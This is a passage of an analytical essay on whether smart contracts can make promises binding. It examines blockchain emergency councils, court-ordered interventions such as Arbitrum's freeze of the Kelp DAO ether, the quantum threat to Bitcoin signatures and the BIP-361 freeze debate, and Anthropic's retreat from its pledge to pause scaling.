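Supporters of written emergency powers point out that people override the rules even without such powers, as they did for The DAO. A project that plans ahead can decide who may act, on what evidence and for how long, and can build more precise tools. Flow restricted 1,060 accounts, while Harmony, which had no precise tool it trusted, erased more than 100,000 honest transactions.

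Some councils use their powers in ways few would object to. On 8 August 2025 a fault stopped Scroll, a network built on top of Ethereum, from producing the proofs it needs to finalise transactions. Scroll Security Council's *[Security Council Report] Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-08-08* (2025) reports that the fault delayed withdrawals but did not put users' money at risk. The council installed the fix and published an account of its actions.

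Elem and Talmon compare these powers to states of emergency in constitutional law, which are supposed to be proportionate and to end when the danger does, but often last longer. Israel, for example, has renewed its state of emergency repeatedly since 1948. Elem and Talmon therefore recommend requiring councils to be reauthorised regularly and projects to publish their criteria for intervening before anything goes wrong.

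Critics reply that a standing power to freeze contracts weakens a promise even if nobody ever uses it. Without that power, an exchange that wants to escape its $50 million contract has to persuade validators, developers and users. If a council can freeze contracts, the exchange only has to persuade, bribe or deceive a handful of people. A council's years of restraint are only weak reassurance, because it may never have faced a decision with so much money at stake.

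Whether an emergency power undermines a commitment depends largely on what the power allows. A council that can pause a contract once for two weeks could delay the customers' payout, but the money would still be there afterward. If the council can renew the pause indefinitely, it could keep the money from them for good, and if it can replace the code or move balances, it could give the money back to the exchange. A written power with a narrow scope and a firm time limit is therefore compatible with many commitments, though not with a promise to pay on a particular day.

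### Who benefits

BNB Chain, Sui, Flow, Harmony and Cronos were responding to attackers, and any money they recovered was meant for the victims. These were mainly restitution overrides, but the people who decided on them also had something to gain, because validators earn the chain's own currency, which loses value if thieves sell large amounts of it. This made the Sui Foundation's abstention a sensible precaution.

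Elem and Talmon built their collection from exploits, so it provides little evidence of how often insiders override the rules for their own benefit. Three other cases give some idea of how such overrides can happen.

**Solend.** In June 2022 one customer of Solend, a lending service on the Solana blockchain, owed about $108 million. He had put up 5.7 million SOL, Solana's currency, as collateral. The price of SOL was falling, and if it reached about $22, the contract would start selling his collateral automatically. Solend feared that a sale that large would crash the market and leave its depositors with losses. On 19 June holders of Solend's token voted to let the company take over his account and sell the collateral privately. The proposal passed within hours with more than 97 percent in favour, but a single wallet had cast roughly nine-tenths of the votes. After a day of public outrage,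 a second vote cancelled the first, and the company never took over the account.

The customer hadn't broken any rules. The plan would have protected Solend and its depositors by suspending the terms of his loan. Public anger stopped the plan, which is encouraging, but nothing in the voting system would have stopped it.

**Juno.** The blockchain Juno had given free coins to holders of a related chain's currency, up to 50,000 per wallet. The investor Takumi Asano received about 3 million because he had spread his holdings over dozens of wallets. He said he was managing the money for others. In April 2022 Juno's coin holders voted, with about 72 percent in favour, to take his coins, then worth some $36 million. Developers copied the wrong destination into the upgrade that moved the coins and sent them to an address nobody controlled, so the chain needed another upgrade to retrieve them.

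The code applied the limit to each wallet because it couldn't tell who owned them. Supporters said Asano had cheated, since the limit was meant to apply to each person. The voters also had an interest in the result, as they gained collective control of the coins and the chain's largest potential seller lost his holdings. Solend's plan didn't go through, but Juno's did, and it is the clearest example here of an override that took property from someone who had followed the code and left it with the people who decided.

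**World Liberty.** In September 2025 World Liberty Financial, a crypto company associated with Donald Trump's family, blocked a wallet belonging to Justin Sun, the entrepreneur from the Steem dispute and one of World Liberty's largest investors. The company's token had been trading for only a few days, and Sun had just moved some of his holdings. Elem and Talmon value the blocked tokens at $107 million. The company said it intervened only to protect users, while Sun denied selling and called for the tokens to be released.

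If Sun was planning to sell, the block supported the price for everyone else, including the company's insiders. If he was doing something improper, it may have protected other holders. The ledger shows that his wallet was blocked, but not which explanation is right. Sun's $75 million investment and many lawyers did not prevent a function in the token's code from blocking him.

World Liberty didn't need validators' help because the power to block addresses was built into the token, not the blockchain. The customers waiting for their $50 million face the same risk if the exchange deposits a token whose issuer can block addresses. Even if nobody can shut down their contract and the chain never forks, the contract might be unable to pay them.

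## Courts and governments against code

The third premise is that no outside power will compel an override. A judge, for example, might want the bankrupt exchange's $50 million to go to its other creditors. Rodrigues argued that a blockchain has no place where a ruling could take effect, so the judge has to find people to give orders to. The judge's power then depends on what those people can do.

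### The order to Oasis

In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million from Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains. The trading firm Jump Crypto, which backed Wormhole, covered the loss. A year later some of the stolen ether was in Oasis, a service for borrowing against collateral deposited in contracts called vaults, and only the thief was supposed to be able to move that ether.

Oazo Apps, the company behind Oasis, had kept administrator keys for upgrading its software, and a weakness in that arrangement let the key holders into the vaults. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a briefing by the English law firm Travers Smith, describes how an affiliate of Jump persuaded the High Court to order Oazo to use the weakness and move the assets. Oazo did so in February 2023.

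Public accounts suggest that nobody designed Oasis to allow this, but the order worked because Oazo was able to carry it out. Makers who think they have given up control should therefore worry about any control they have kept by accident, since a court can order them to use it.

In a harder case the same month, the Court of Appeal considered whether Bitcoin's developers had a legal duty to help Tulip Trading, which said it had lost access to its bitcoin. The judges decided only that the question was serious enough for a trial, and the claim never got a full one. According to Travers Smith, which acted in the case, the answer depends on how much control the developers have over the code. If a court found that they had enough, it could in principle order them to write an override, but they would still have to persuade thousands of strangers to install it.

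### Arbitrum and the Kelp DAO ether

On 18 April 2026 attackers sent a false message to a bridge used by Kelp DAO, a service that issues rsETH, a token representing staked ether. The bridge relied on a single verifier, which approved the message, and the attackers received 116,500 unbacked rsETH, nominally worth $292 million. They used these tokens as collateral to borrow about $236 million of ether from Aave and other lending services. About 30,766 ether, worth $71 million, ended up on Arbitrum One, a network built on top of Ethereum.

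Arbitrum has a security council of twelve people, any nine of whom can change its core contracts immediately. Late on 20 April they moved the ether without the thief's key. Messages from Ethereum enter Arbitrum through a contract called the inbox, which normally doesn't let one person send a message in another's name. According to the council's own report, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), it took three steps:

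1. The council replaced the inbox with a version that allowed it to impersonate another sender.
2. It sent a message in the name of the thief's address, transferring the ether to an address that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders could unlock.
3. It put the old inbox back.

All three happened within one Ethereum transaction, so nobody had time to react and the chain never stopped. Arbitrum said that law enforcement had given it information about the thief's identity, as The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported, but it was not acting on a court order. Several people replying to the council's report approved of the freeze but objected that the council had never published criteria for using this power. One asked whether the authorities had requested the freeze. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* reports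 that critics mainly feared somebody could later compel the council to freeze anyone's money.

Eleven days later, a court intervened to stop the money from going back. Aave, Kelp and others wanted Arbitrum's token holders, known collectively as Arbitrum DAO, to release the ether to a relief fund for the victims. Three groups of plaintiffs wanted it to go towards their unpaid American terrorism judgments against North Korea, which Unchained puts at more than $877 million before interest. Investigators suspected the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit, of the Kelp theft. The plaintiffs argued that if Lazarus had taken the ether, it was North Korean property and could be used to pay the judgments.

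The creditors' lawyer, Gerstein, pasted a restraining notice into the DAO's own forum, with a federal court's authorisation to serve it (*Constitutional AIP*, 2026). The notice forbade the DAO to transfer the ether and warned that disobedience was punishable as contempt of court. Under the New York statute it quoted, creditors need only name the property in the notice and state that the debtor has an interest in it, without first proving that the debtor owns it. If they are wrong, they are liable for damages to the real owner.

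It isn't obvious how anyone could discipline a crowd of token holders. ForkLog reported that the court papers treated the DAO as a general partnership, in which partners can be personally liable, so voting to release the ether might have put the voters themselves at risk. They backed the release anyway, although the ether still couldn't lawfully be moved after the vote. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) gives the result as 90.96 percent in favour, with about 9 percent abstaining.

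Aave's American company asked the court to lift the restraint, arguing that nobody had proved North Korea's involvement and that holding stolen goods for a while doesn't make a thief their owner. On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett issued a two-page order allowing an on-chain vote to send the ether to a wallet Aave controlled. Under the order, according to index.vn, people who started the transfer or voted for it "shall not be in violation" of the notice. In return, Aave agreed to be bound by the notice. As The Defiant pointed out, the ruling was procedural and didn't decide whether the theft victims or the families with judgments had the better claim.

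The judge kept control over what happened to the money without interfering with Arbitrum's code. Her order also allowed the money to pass from a loose group of token holders to a company with lawyers and assets to lose, which is much easier for a court to deal with.

While the ether was in the thief's wallet, the families had nobody they could usefully serve with legal papers. The council changed that by moving the ether to an address under the DAO's control, which let the families say that the DAO had custody of it. One commentator quoted by ForkLog said the council had not done the DAO a favor. But if the council had done nothing, the thief would probably have kept everything.

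### The Binance theft

Six months later, on 29 October 2026, hackers stole a much larger sum, about $6.36 billion, from the exchange Binance. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) reports that Tether, which issues a dollar token, froze $971 million of it 37 minutes after the main sweep. Circle, which issues another, froze $823 million three minutes later. The hackers still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, which nobody could freeze because neither currency has an issuer.

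Arbitrum's council could still reach some of the ether because of where the hackers had put it. The council used its power a second time and secured 8,426 ether, along with 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token.

The courts concentrated on the companies that could control the tokens. In November a court in Abu Dhabi ordered Circle, World Liberty Financial and 16 other firms to keep stolen tokens frozen, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that, according to Binance, some issuers and exchanges wanted a court order before they would release anything, which complicates the picture of companies giving in to the state. A court order gives a company some protection, because if it hands millions of dollars to the wrong claimant, it may have to pay the right one as well.

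Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against the hackers themselves, whom it couldn't identify. DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* says that Binance can serve the order through a message on the blockchain and keeps a list of 26,000 linked addresses. The order is probably most useful against exchanges that later receive the coins, because an exchange in London would find it harder to ignore than a hacker in Pyongyang would.

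By then the people around Arbitrum had become more careful. Binance asked the DAO to return the frozen assets, and its proposal made the transfer conditional on "compliance with any applicable legal restraints". It also offered to cover legal claims against the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, which develops the software. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote reached its quorum on 2 December, with 160.6 million ARB in favour. Voting was due to close two days later, but even if the proposal passed, no money would move for at least 18 days, which gives a court plenty of time to intervene.

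### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash was a mixer, a service that hides where coins came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a pool with many other people's deposits. Later she withdraws the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that one of the deposits is hers without revealing which. Tornado Cash had no council, and its main contracts had no administrator after 2020, when its developers gave up the power to change the pools.

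On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by the Lazarus Group. It blacklisted the addresses of the smart contracts, in effect banning Americans from dealing with the code itself.

The pools kept working as before, but the website went offline, the code-hosting service GitHub suspended the developers' accounts, and Circle froze its tokens at the listed addresses. The analytics firm Chainalysis estimated that the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68 percent in the 30 days after the sanctions. A fall like this also makes a mixer less private, since each remaining user has fewer others to hide among.

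Several users sued. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The statute allowed it to block foreign "property", and the judges reasoned that something is property only if somebody can own it. They held that nobody could own the unchangeable contracts, because nobody could stop anyone else from using them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its blacklist in March 2025.

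So giving up the keys had a legal effect as well as a technical one. But the legal protection depends on the judges' reading of a 1977 law, which they left to Congress to update. If Congress extended that law to cover software that nobody owns, the same contracts could go back on the list even if their code hadn't changed.

The developers fared worse than the contracts. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The court held him responsible even though nobody could change the pools, because he had helped to build them that way. American prosecutors charged two others, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in 2023. In August 2025, five months after the Treasury lifted the sanctions, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on charges of money laundering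 and sanctions evasion.

These prosecutions don't quite show what happens to people who have given up all control. The American prosecutors stressed the control that the developers had kept, including over a website that they ran and could have changed. Someone who published a contract and then walked away would have a better defence, but I doubt that would reassure many people who have read about Pertsev.

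### Validators who left transactions out

The sanctions also affected validators, even though the Treasury hadn't given them any specific order. Most Ethereum validators get their blocks from specialist builders through intermediaries called relays, and some of the largest relays began rejecting blocks that contained transactions with the blacklisted addresses.

*Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) found that 46 percent of Ethereum's blocks came from participants who intended to comply with the sanctions. It also found that the average wait for Tornado Cash transactions rose by 85 percent, from about 16 seconds in August 2022 to about 29 seconds that November.

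The delay is short because a transaction needs only one willing block producer. If a share *c* of blocks excludes it, and the others have room, then

**average wait = 1 / (1 − *c*) blocks**

At 46 percent, the average wait is 1.85 blocks, or about 22 seconds at Ethereum's pace of one block every 12 seconds. At 90 percent, it is ten blocks, or two minutes. Even at 99 percent, a user would get through in about 20 minutes.

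The formula breaks down if a majority of validators also refuse to build on any block containing a blacklisted transaction. They could then keep such transactions out altogether, just as a majority attacker could. Validators didn't do this. Leaving out a transaction costs a validator a small fee, while rejecting other people's valid blocks would have started an open fight over who controls the chain. A direct legal order to large staking companies would be a harder test than the sanctions were.

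### Whether an off switch attracts orders

Courts and governments may be more likely to order an override when someone has the power to carry it out. Oasis and the Binance injunction fit this pattern well. When no one has that power, the pressure may shift to developers, validators and users, which is consistent with Tornado Cash.

Arbitrum fits less neatly, because its council used the power voluntarily and the order that followed told the DAO not to release the money. The critics' fear that somebody will compel the council to freeze an ordinary user's money is plausible after Oasis, but neither Arbitrum freeze is an example of it. Both freezes show that people who can move an asset become the natural target for everyone with a claim to it. Those claims may also conflict. Travers Smith warns that a council might trace stolen money to the wrong address and take it from an innocent person,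 who could then sue.

Pressure on bystanders cut Tornado Cash's use by about two thirds, but it did not let the government take the ether in the pools or stop its owners from withdrawing it. Pressuring bystanders, like taking down a website, is much less effective against a promise that somebody has already funded.

The judge in the exchange's bankruptcy would therefore have very different options depending on how the exchange had set up its contract.

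| Where the $50 million sits | Whom the judge could order | What the order could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| A contract that the exchange can pause | The exchange | Stop the payout |
| Dollar tokens in a contract with no off switch | The company that issues the tokens | Freeze the money, whatever the contract does |
| Ether in such a contract on Arbitrum | The council's members, whose names are public | Move the ether, if nine of them comply |
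| Ether in such a contract on Ethereum | Validators and relays the judge can identify | Probably only a delay |

Only the last arrangement comes close to satisfying the third premise, and even then the court could let the contract pay out and then order the exchange's customers to return the $50 million to the bankrupt estate. Exchanges usually check their customers' identities, so the court would have a list of who received the money. Customers beyond the court's reach might keep their share, but the others would have to argue in court that the contract had given them a right to it.

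## What happens to the rules when the cryptography weakens

The fourth premise is that the code and its cryptography are sound. Faulty code has cost users of Compound and Balancer a lot of money, but the signatures worked as designed. Someone who learned to forge signatures could take coins without finding a bug, because the network would accept the forged transactions as valid. Bitcoin's users are now arguing about how to prepare for this. One proposal would eventually freeze coins whose owners have not upgraded. That would break a promise people have relied on since 2009, that whoever holds the private key can spend the coins.

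### Why an exposed key matters

A private key is a secret number from which the owner's software calculates a public key. The calculation is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. A toy version raises 3 to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by 17. If the secret is 7, then 3^7 = 2,187 and the remainder is 11. Someone who sees only the 11 has to try one power after another until they reach 7. Bitcoin uses points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, and secrets of up to 78 digits. With the best published method, an ordinary computer would need about 2^128 steps, far more than anyone could carry out.

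In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could reverse the calculation much faster, though nobody is known to have built one large enough. Hashes would be less vulnerable. According to *a discussion on quantum resistant upgrade paths for bitcoin* (2026), breaking a 256-bit hash would still take roughly 2^128 attempts.

A thief needs to see a public key before he can derive the private key from it, so a coin's risk depends on how its owner has received and spent bitcoin.

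- **The oldest payments**, including those to Satoshi Nakamoto, put the public key itself on the ledger.
- **Most later addresses** show only a hash of the key. The key appears when the owner first spends from the address, so any coins left there, or sent there afterwards, are exposed.
- **Taproot addresses**, which Bitcoin introduced in 2021, show a public key again.
- **Any payment** from the current address types reveals a key while it waits for a miner. A very fast thief could use those minutes to send the coins elsewhere.

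*Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 34 percent of all bitcoin, or about 6.8 million coins, had a visible public key on 1 March 2026. Many of these coins belong to active users, who can move them to safer addresses. Researchers attribute about 1.1 million of the 6.8 million to Satoshi, who has not been heard from publicly in years and may be dead. At the early December 2026 price of about $48,000, those 1.1 million coins were worth about $53 billion.

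### What BIP-361 would do

The 2026 proposal by Lopp and colleagues, Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 361 (BIP-361), is still a draft. It assumes that Bitcoin first adopts a new kind of signature that quantum computers can't forge. It began as a harsher plan, *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal*, which Lopp (2025) sent to Bitcoin's developers in July 2025.

| Phase | July 2025 plan | Version of June 2026 |
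|---|---|---|
| A, about three years after the start | Nobody can send coins to old address types, though owners can still move coins out of them | The same |
| B, two years later | Nodes reject every old signature, so any coins left behind are frozen | Nodes accept an old signature only with further proof that the spender is the real owner |
| C, no date | A possible later fork lets some owners recover frozen coins | No separate phase, because recovery is part of phase B |

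Combining recovery with phase B makes the proposal easier to adopt. The 2025 plan would have banned old signatures and then probably needed a hard fork to let some owners recover their coins, because a soft fork can only narrow the rules. The newer version needs only soft forks, so people who run old software would stay on the same chain. This also makes the change harder for opponents to avoid. In 2016, opponents of Ethereum's fork could keep the old rules by not updating their software, but opponents of BIP-361 would have to organise a split themselves.

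The further proof depends on the owner knowing something that the thief can't work out. Most wallets since 2012 have derived their keys from a master secret, often in this order:

1. The wallet starts from a secret seed.
2. It calculates a parent key from the seed.
3. It hashes the parent key to produce the private key for one address.
4. It calculates the public key from that private key.

A quantum thief could reverse step 4 and obtain the private key, but couldn't reverse the hash in step 3. The real owner could therefore use a zero-knowledge proof to show that she knows the parent key without revealing it. Lopp and colleagues say that if such methods can cover most bitcoin, the restriction will be "at most mildly confiscatory". They don't yet know how much of the supply the methods can cover.

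No known method can distinguish an owner of the oldest coins from a thief who has derived the private keys. Those keys didn't come from a seed, so the thief would know everything the owner knew. If someone claimed Satoshi's coins a day after phase B began, nobody could tell whether the claimant was Satoshi or a thief.

For these coins, Lopp and colleagues support a separate proposal, Hourglass, which would limit how fast anyone could spend them. At a limit of one 50-bitcoin payment per block, for example, spending Satoshi's coins would take at least 22,000 blocks, or about five months. This support is in tension with the rest of BIP-361, which objects that slowing thieves down would lead to bidding wars over fees and subsidise miners. Without Hourglass, phase B would freeze the oldest coins permanently.

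The timetable is also slow compared with the danger. Lopp and colleagues cite an estimate that a quantum computer able to break Bitcoin's signatures could arrive as early as 2027 to 2030. Even if the five years had started on 1 January 2027, phase B would not have begun until 2032.

### The dispute over freezing

Supporters of a freeze point out that an absent owner would lose her coins anyway. If signatures can be forged, the old rule no longer protects her, and the only question left is whether a thief gets the coins. A deadline would also push exchanges and ordinary users to upgrade, which Bitcoin's users have historically been slow to do. Lopp adds that a careful thief could collect private keys for months before spending anything, so a freeze adopted after the first theft might come too late.

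Antoine Riard, a Bitcoin developer, replied that taking coins without their owners' consent would set a dangerous precedent. Once the community had done it for one extraordinary reason, people could find others. Riard agreed that a quantum attacker would be a thief, but wanted developers to offer safer addresses, urge everyone to use them and then accept whatever happened to the price. He said companies worried about the price could buy insurance. Lopp called the fear of a precedent fair, but answered that a community may also protect itself against threats.

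Tadge Dryja, another developer, preferred freezing to theft but thought the 2025 plan would backfire. He expected that if adopting the new signatures started a countdown to banning the old ones, people who liked the old ones would try to block both the adoption and the ban. Dryja also objected that the plan would freeze coins whose keys had never appeared. Their owners could spend them safely by first publishing a hash that commits to a payment and later revealing the key. A thief who saw the key then would be too late to make an earlier commitment. The rescue methods in the 2026 draft partly meet this objection.

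Neither freezing the coins nor leaving them spendable keeps the whole promise. Without a freeze, a valid signature still moves the coins, but the signer may be a thief. A freeze stops the thief, but it also locks out any owner who missed the deadline and can't prove who she is. For that owner, a freeze is better than theft only if she cares who else has her money. A freeze could also leave her worse off, because without it she might still have moved her coins before a thief reached them.

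Some owners of long-inactive coins still have their keys. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CoinDesk report that on 3 December 2026 four wallets, inactive since Bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoin to newer types of address. An outsider might reasonably have assumed after nearly 17 years that the keys were lost. A supporter of BIP-361 could point out that these owners moved promptly once they had a reason to. Still, nobody can tell from the ledger how many other owners with working keys are on a long voyage, in prison or not reading the news.

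### The warning of December 2026

The four wallets moved within hours of a warning from the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects government secrets. The NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In the passage Tsai quotes, the agency explained that frontier "SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI) companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reported a joint statement that the advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

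The discoveries remain unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how close anyone is to forging a bitcoin signature. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

Some people have confused the warning with results that Anthropic published on 30 November. An internal version of its AI model Claude had found a new quantum attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main American post-quantum standards. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack did not break those standards but expected the attack to improve. NIST, which sets the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Britain's cybersecurity agency says the unpublished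 discoveries are a separate matter, according to The Record.

AI may therefore affect the fourth premise both by weakening the signatures that blockchains use now and by finding faults in their replacements. Riard warned in 2025 that moving to lattices would bring no certainty, because mathematicians might find new flaws there too. Shen (2026) reported in *Bitcoin developers detail post-quantum upgrade as industry giants pledge support* that a design Bitcoin's developers described on 8 December relies chiefly on SHRINCS, a signature scheme built from hashes rather than lattices. The design also offers a larger elliptic curve as an option to ease adoption. A larger curve makes attacks by ordinary computers harder but would not stop a sufficiently large quantum computer.

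*Bitcoin faces its biggest crisis yet* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's price fell by more than 20 percent in a week, to around $48,000. The warning probably contributed, but Marion Laboure of Deutsche Bank also pointed to tighter monetary policy, withdrawals from bitcoin funds and competition from AI companies for investors' money. A lower price weakens Bitcoin's other protections. At $48,000, miners earn about $21.6 million a day in new coins, compared with the roughly $36 million a day in total payments that Budish used. By Budish's reasoning, the cost of a majority attack falls in proportion to miners' earnings.

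On 3 December nine Bitcoin developers, including Pieter Wuille, one of the most experienced, made post-quantum signatures their top priority. CoinLab's *Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures top priority* (2026) reports that they promised draft proposals by the end of January 2027. A draft is far from a working upgrade, and Cryptured's *Bitcoin developers set post-quantum signature draft target* (2026) notes that they set no date for activating one. Adding safer signatures also doesn't settle what happens to the old coins.

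### Whether holders will take the gain

Lopp and colleagues acknowledge that other holders profit when coins never move. They quote Satoshi's remark that lost coins make everyone else's coins slightly more valuable and are like "a donation to everyone", and they call the recovery of such coins by quantum computer "a theft from everyone". If thieves sold Satoshi's 1.1 million coins into a market with about 18.9 million others, the number of coins in use would grow by about 5.8 percent. A freeze would spare the other holders that dilution. Those holders would decide on the freeze together with miners and developers, and most of the owners who stood to lose would not be there to object.

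This makes the dispute a test of whether people will break a rule when breaking it pays. So far, many large holders say they won't. Prior (2026), in *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures*, reports that both Tether and the investment company Strive reject freezing Satoshi's coins. The position of Michael Saylor, executive chairman of the bitcoin-holding company Strategy, is less clear. He had suggested phasing out vulnerable signatures and permanently keeping unmoved coins out of circulation. After Cory Klippsten, head of Swan Bitcoin, called this "coin confiscation", Saylor wrote that he would "endorse no BIP, soft fork, hard fork, or coin freeze" for now, and would wait for clear evidence and a consensus.

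Rob Hamilton, head of the bitcoin insurance company AnchorWatch, wants to separate the moral and legal questions from worries about the market. EconoTimes' *AnchorWatch CEO Opposes Freezing Satoshi-Linked Bitcoin During Quantum Upgrade Debate* (2026) quotes him as favouring "letting the coin sit".

These statements are weaker evidence that the rule will hold than they seem, because refusing to freeze coins costs little while nobody can forge a signature. Suppose a company holds 10,000 bitcoin, worth $480 million. It expects that sales by thieves would cut the price by 20 percent, costing it $96 million, and that a freeze would frighten buyers and cut the price by 5 percent, costing it $24 million. If it puts the chance of a theft at one in ten, a freeze saves it an expected $9.6 million and costs $24 million, so it has a financial reason to defend the rule. If it becomes certain that thieves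 are coming, the saving rises to $96 million and it has a financial reason to support the freeze.

Saylor would consider such a mandatory change if somebody produced independently verified proof that people could forge old signatures in practice. Dryja also expected broad agreement on freezing exposed coins once there was proof. Waiting for proof is sensible because it avoids destroying property over a threat that may never arrive, but it means the rule is least secure when the owners of old coins most need other people to respect it.

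Someone could prove that the cryptography can be broken without stealing anything. In spring 2026, according to the internet company Cloudflare, Google announced a much better quantum method for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography. It kept the method secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that it had one. A laboratory with a working machine could demonstrate it by breaking a test key, but a thief would have no reason to reveal the capability.

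Miners have mixed incentives. If two thieves derived the key to the same 50 bitcoin, worth $2.4 million, they could try to outbid each other in fees, and most of the money might end up with the miners. Hamilton described a similar contest in which attackers could bribe miners. A freeze would end this income, but a collapse in bitcoin's price would make the miners' machines nearly worthless. It isn't obvious which would matter more to them, and a soft fork would be hard to enforce without miners' cooperation.

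If the cryptography fails, a sufficiently advanced quantum computer could take Satoshi's coins only while the network accepts the old signatures. If people agree to change the rules so that nodes reject those signatures, even a perfect forgery is useless. Charles Hoskinson, founder of the blockchain Cardano, argues that no policy or consensus could prevent the theft, but that holds only until the rules change.

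### A contract that nobody can repair

Ethereum's signatures have a similar weakness. In early December Buterin warned that its validators were "no longer comfortably safe", as Roberts reported, and said that he and others were rushing to build an upgrade. Someone who could forge validators' signatures might make honest validators lose their stake by signing conflicting blocks in their names, or make two versions of the ledger appear final.

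The exchange's $50 million sits in a contract with no private key, so a thief couldn't release it by forging a signature, as he could with an ordinary account. But the contract pays out if any coins leave the exchange's reserve address, which does have a key. A thief who forged that address's signature could move the reserve and trigger the payout, and so could a customer with the right equipment. The exchange could also move the coins itself and blame a forger, since the ledger would look the same either way. It would then have a much more sympathetic argument for an override than regret.

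Nobody kept a way to change the contract, so it can't be updated to distinguish the owner's signature from a forged one. The exchange could move its reserve to a safer address, but that would trigger the payout. Only the people who run Ethereum could protect the old address, by changing which signatures the chain accepts, and they would have to decide what counts as proof of ownership. A promise meant to last for decades will probably need such repairs, so its beneficiaries have to trust those people to fix the cryptography without changing the promise's terms.

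## AI companies' safety pledges and what code could enforce

In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Nothing outside the company enforced the promise, and Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. A smart contract could have made the promise harder to withdraw, but only if the code could tell when safety measures had fallen behind. The fifth premise, that a rule depends only on facts the code can observe, covers this condition.

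### The pledge and its removal

The promise was part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which required matching safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. In the 2023 version, the company wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and pointed out that it was acting unilaterally. The last edition before the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

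Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, divides the company's earlier promises into two groups. Anthropic will keep some whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The stricter standards are now recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

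An appendix lists what Anthropic promises in three situations involving competitors. A "highly capable" model here is roughly one that could automate or greatly speed up AI research.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
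| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race where at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which is when keeping a promise to pause would hurt Anthropic most.

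On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, as current. In it, the company adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic was always free to do that, so the sentence states an intention without binding the company to anything.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all AI developers do. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had moved slowly, and that no company could meet the strictest standards alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes its highest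 level of security against theft of a model as "currently not possible".

Critics accused the company of breaking its promise. Williams and Freund discuss this charge in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI that gives only their own views. They point out that the policy had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But many people believed the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

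Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release dangerous models. They came to see it more favourably because the company would now publish regular risk reports, which would also cover some models it uses only internally. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred honesty about this to a promise that nobody would keep. They still worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies, will copy the retreat without the added openness.

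Anthropic rewrote the promise before the situation it covered had arisen, so "broken" is not quite the right word. But that distinction is little help to anyone who relied on the promise, just as Maria's deposit would give her partner little protection if she could reset its release date.

### Was the old pledge a commitment device?

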